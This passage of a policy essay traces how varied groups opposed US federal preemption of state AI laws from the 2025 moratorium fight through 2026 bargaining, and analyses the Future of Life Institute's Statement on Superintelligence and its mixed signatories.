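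These differences hardly mattered in 2025, because opponents of the 10-year AI moratorium only had to agree on rejecting it. Democrats on a Senate committee even presented the differences as a strength, in a list titled *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium*. Encode, a youth-led group, had campaigned for rules on catastrophic risk only a year earlier as a co-sponsor of California's SB 1047. Its entry on the list instead warned about deepfake pornography and fraud against the elderly, reasons that most senators would find persuasive.

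Some of the opposition was well coordinated. Common Sense Media (2025), a children's advocacy group, Encode and two other groups led 77 organisations. EPIC (2025), a privacy group, joined more than 140 organisations in a letter that mentioned two camps' concerns, discrimination and "unpredictable safety risks", in the same sentence. Americans for Responsible Innovation helped organise a coalition of more than 130 groups and another of 260 state legislators.

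At the end of June, Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, a leading Republican critic of the moratorium, agreed to a compromise with Ted Cruz, its main supporter in the Senate. The moratorium would last five years and exempt state laws on child safety and on the use of creators' likenesses. LawAI, a legal research group close to the catastrophic-risk camp, then supplied an argument about protecting children. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* reports that LawAI found the exemptions might not work as Blackburn intended, and that advocacy groups passed its analysis to Senate leaders.

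Meanwhile, Bannon and the conservative lawyer Mike Davis ran their own campaign. Nguyen reports in *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium* that Davis privately urged Trump's staff to stay out of the dispute, and that he credited 3,000 people with contacting senators' offices 9,000 times. The Future of Life Institute's chief lobbyist said Bannon and Davis's account was largely accurate, but Blackburn's office denied that Bannon had persuaded her. Bannon seems to have worked in parallel with the civil rights groups and the Democrats, since Nguyen describes no joint plan with either.

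Blackburn withdrew from the deal, and early on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. That margin overstates the opposition to the moratorium. Only four Republicans had to join the Democrats for the amendment to pass, but 52 did, including Cruz, once they could see that the moratorium would fail. Transformer considers the result more a victory for opponents of the technology industry than for AI safety, and guesses that a moratorium limited to laws on extreme risks would have passed. That seems likely, because Blackburn had been ready to accept a moratorium that spared the laws she cared about.

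Amba Kak, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, pointed out the alliance's weakness soon afterwards. Kak said it is easy to agree on "what we don't want" and harder to say what people do want.

### The split on the American right

In November 2025, the moratorium's supporters tried to attach a similar ban to a defence bill. Demand Progress' *250+ Orgs to Congress* (2025) announced a letter opposing the ban from more than 250 organisations, including unions, parents' groups and artists. UnHerd (2025) listed Bannon, Florida's Republican governor Ron DeSantis and California's Democratic governor Gavin Newsom among the opponents. Congress left the ban out, and Trump issued his December order against state laws instead.

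By then, Trump's supporters were openly divided. *Inside ‘the Most Brutal Fight in Washington’* (Mitchell, 2026) describes four groups. The accelerationists include David Sacks and Marc Andreessen. Populists such as Bannon want to protect jobs. Pro-family conservatives put children's well-being and human dignity first, and national-security conservatives such as Senator Josh Hawley want to stop China from obtaining American chips. Tim Estes, who runs an AI company for children and sides with the last three groups, told Mitchell that they make up more than 80 per cent of Trump's base, but he gave no source for the figure.

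The pro-family group openly disagrees with the accelerationists about deep core beliefs. Daniel Cochrane of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, thinks the real dispute is over what it means for people to flourish, because somebody who regards human nature as material and programmable will answer differently from somebody who believes in a soul. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies complains that technology companies treat AI as fragile and in need of protection, when families and children are the ones who need protecting. He also thinks Silicon Valley lacks the wisdom to answer moral questions alone.

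An ethics researcher could agree with that last remark and still disagree with Toscano about nearly everything else. Toscano wants religious communities to have more influence over AI policy, while an ethics researcher would more likely start with workers and minorities. Blackburn's proposed federal rulebook has the same problem. She promised it would protect "children, creators, conservatives, and communities", and the mention of conservatives would put off many of the people who had helped defeat the moratorium.

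### Bargaining over preemption in 2026

On 20 March 2026 the White House published a framework for a federal law that would override state AI laws. Opponents could no longer simply reject the idea, because the framework offered some of them what they wanted. Mitchell reports that Janet Vestal Kelly, whose new child-safety group Alliance for a Better Future planned to spend at least $10 million, called it "an excellent start" and welcomed its support for age verification. "We just have to make deals," said Jon Schweppe of the American Principles Project, another pro-family group.

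Nathan Leamer of Build American AI, part of a $100 million accelerationist political operation, said that child protections were the only way to get the child-safety coalition to support preemption. An alliance that agrees only on stopping something is vulnerable to this kind of offer, because each member would settle for a different concession. The last column of the table lists the federal measure that would probably do most to win over each group.

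| Opponents of the accelerationists | Main concern | Federal measure that might win them over |
|---|---|---|
| Child-safety conservatives | Harm to children and families | Age verification and rules for chatbots |
| Populists | Lost jobs and the power of a few executives | Protection for workers and limits on large companies |
| National-security conservatives | American technology strengthening China | Stricter export controls on chips |
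| AI ethics and civil rights groups | Discrimination, fraud and surveillance | Protections at least as strong as the states' |
| Catastrophic-risk groups | Loss of control over advanced AI | Binding safety rules for frontier developers |

Age verification could also divide the alliance. Many civil liberties groups oppose it because adults would have to identify themselves to read or watch lawful material. In 2025 child-safety and civil liberties groups could defend the states' right to legislate without discussing which laws the states should pass, but a federal law has to set specific rules.

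A bipartisan draft bill in June drew two complaints with different remedies. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed to override state laws for three years, and a safety group complained that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Demand Progress and more than 130 unions, consumer groups and other organisations objected that the bill would stop states from enforcing their safeguards. Stronger safety rules could have satisfied the safety group while leaving the other organisations just as opposed.

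The alliance held together better than one might expect given these disagreements. The main federal bills of early December leave stronger state laws in place. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported in late November that technology companies had lost fights over preemption in the Senate and in Connecticut, and that Congress was considering a federal "floor", a minimum standard that states could exceed. A floor suits the alliance because its members don't have to agree on how strict the rules should be, and each can keep campaigning for stronger laws in the states where it has support.

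Some of the opposition to preemption has become sustained coordination. Demand Progress organised mass letters against it in May 2025, November 2025 and 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that EPIC has contested every federal move on preemption since December 2025. The lists of signatories are weaker evidence of coordination, because many organisations may have only added their names. The most durable cooperation seems to be among consumer, privacy, labour and child-safety groups that had worked on technology policy before, which fits the evidence that earlier contacts matter. The populists have mostly continued to oppose preemption without coordinating with these groups.

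### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute took a different approach in its October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence. The statement's single sentence calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. A short preamble mentions fears about jobs, freedom, dignity, national security and extinction without ranking them. Signatories could therefore give their own reasons, as Sunstein would recommend.

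The signatories were an even stranger mixture than in the moratorium fight. Early ones included Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the papal adviser Paolo Benanti, and Prince Harry and his wife Meghan. More than 100,000 people eventually signed. Accelerationists had no reason to join, since the prohibition would stop the development they most want. The best-known critics from the ethics camp, such as Gebru and Bender, were not among the prominent names either. Someone who thinks superintelligence is a marketing fantasy gains little by asking governments to ban it, and may worry that a ban would make it seem real.

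The statement's first condition suits people who trust scientists to decide, and the second suits people who want the public to have the final say. The signatories did not have to decide what would happen if the conditions conflicted, for instance if most researchers were satisfied and most voters were not. Nor did they have to agree on whether people should ever build superintelligence. Bengio might accept it once someone had shown how to control it, whereas a signatory who considers the project blasphemous would presumably object however safe it was.

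Enforcement would expose the differences fastest. A serious version of the prohibition would need international inspectors with access to data centres, which many scientists in the catastrophic-risk camp would welcome. Bannon has spent much of his career attacking international institutions, and it is hard to imagine him supporting one that could inspect American companies. The statement is more specific than a promise to develop AI responsibly, because it names something to prohibit. But it doesn't say who would define superintelligence, look for it or punish offenders, so Stix and Maas's warning about vague agreements still applies.

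No major government has adopted the prohibition, and signing was all that most signatories did together. Some of the statement's breadth has reappeared in more practical work, such as the September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, which brought the institute together with Public Citizen on the left and the Institute for Family Studies on the right. The letter committed them to supporting binding government standards, but they did not have to agree on whether those standards should deal first with children, discrimination or the loss of human control.
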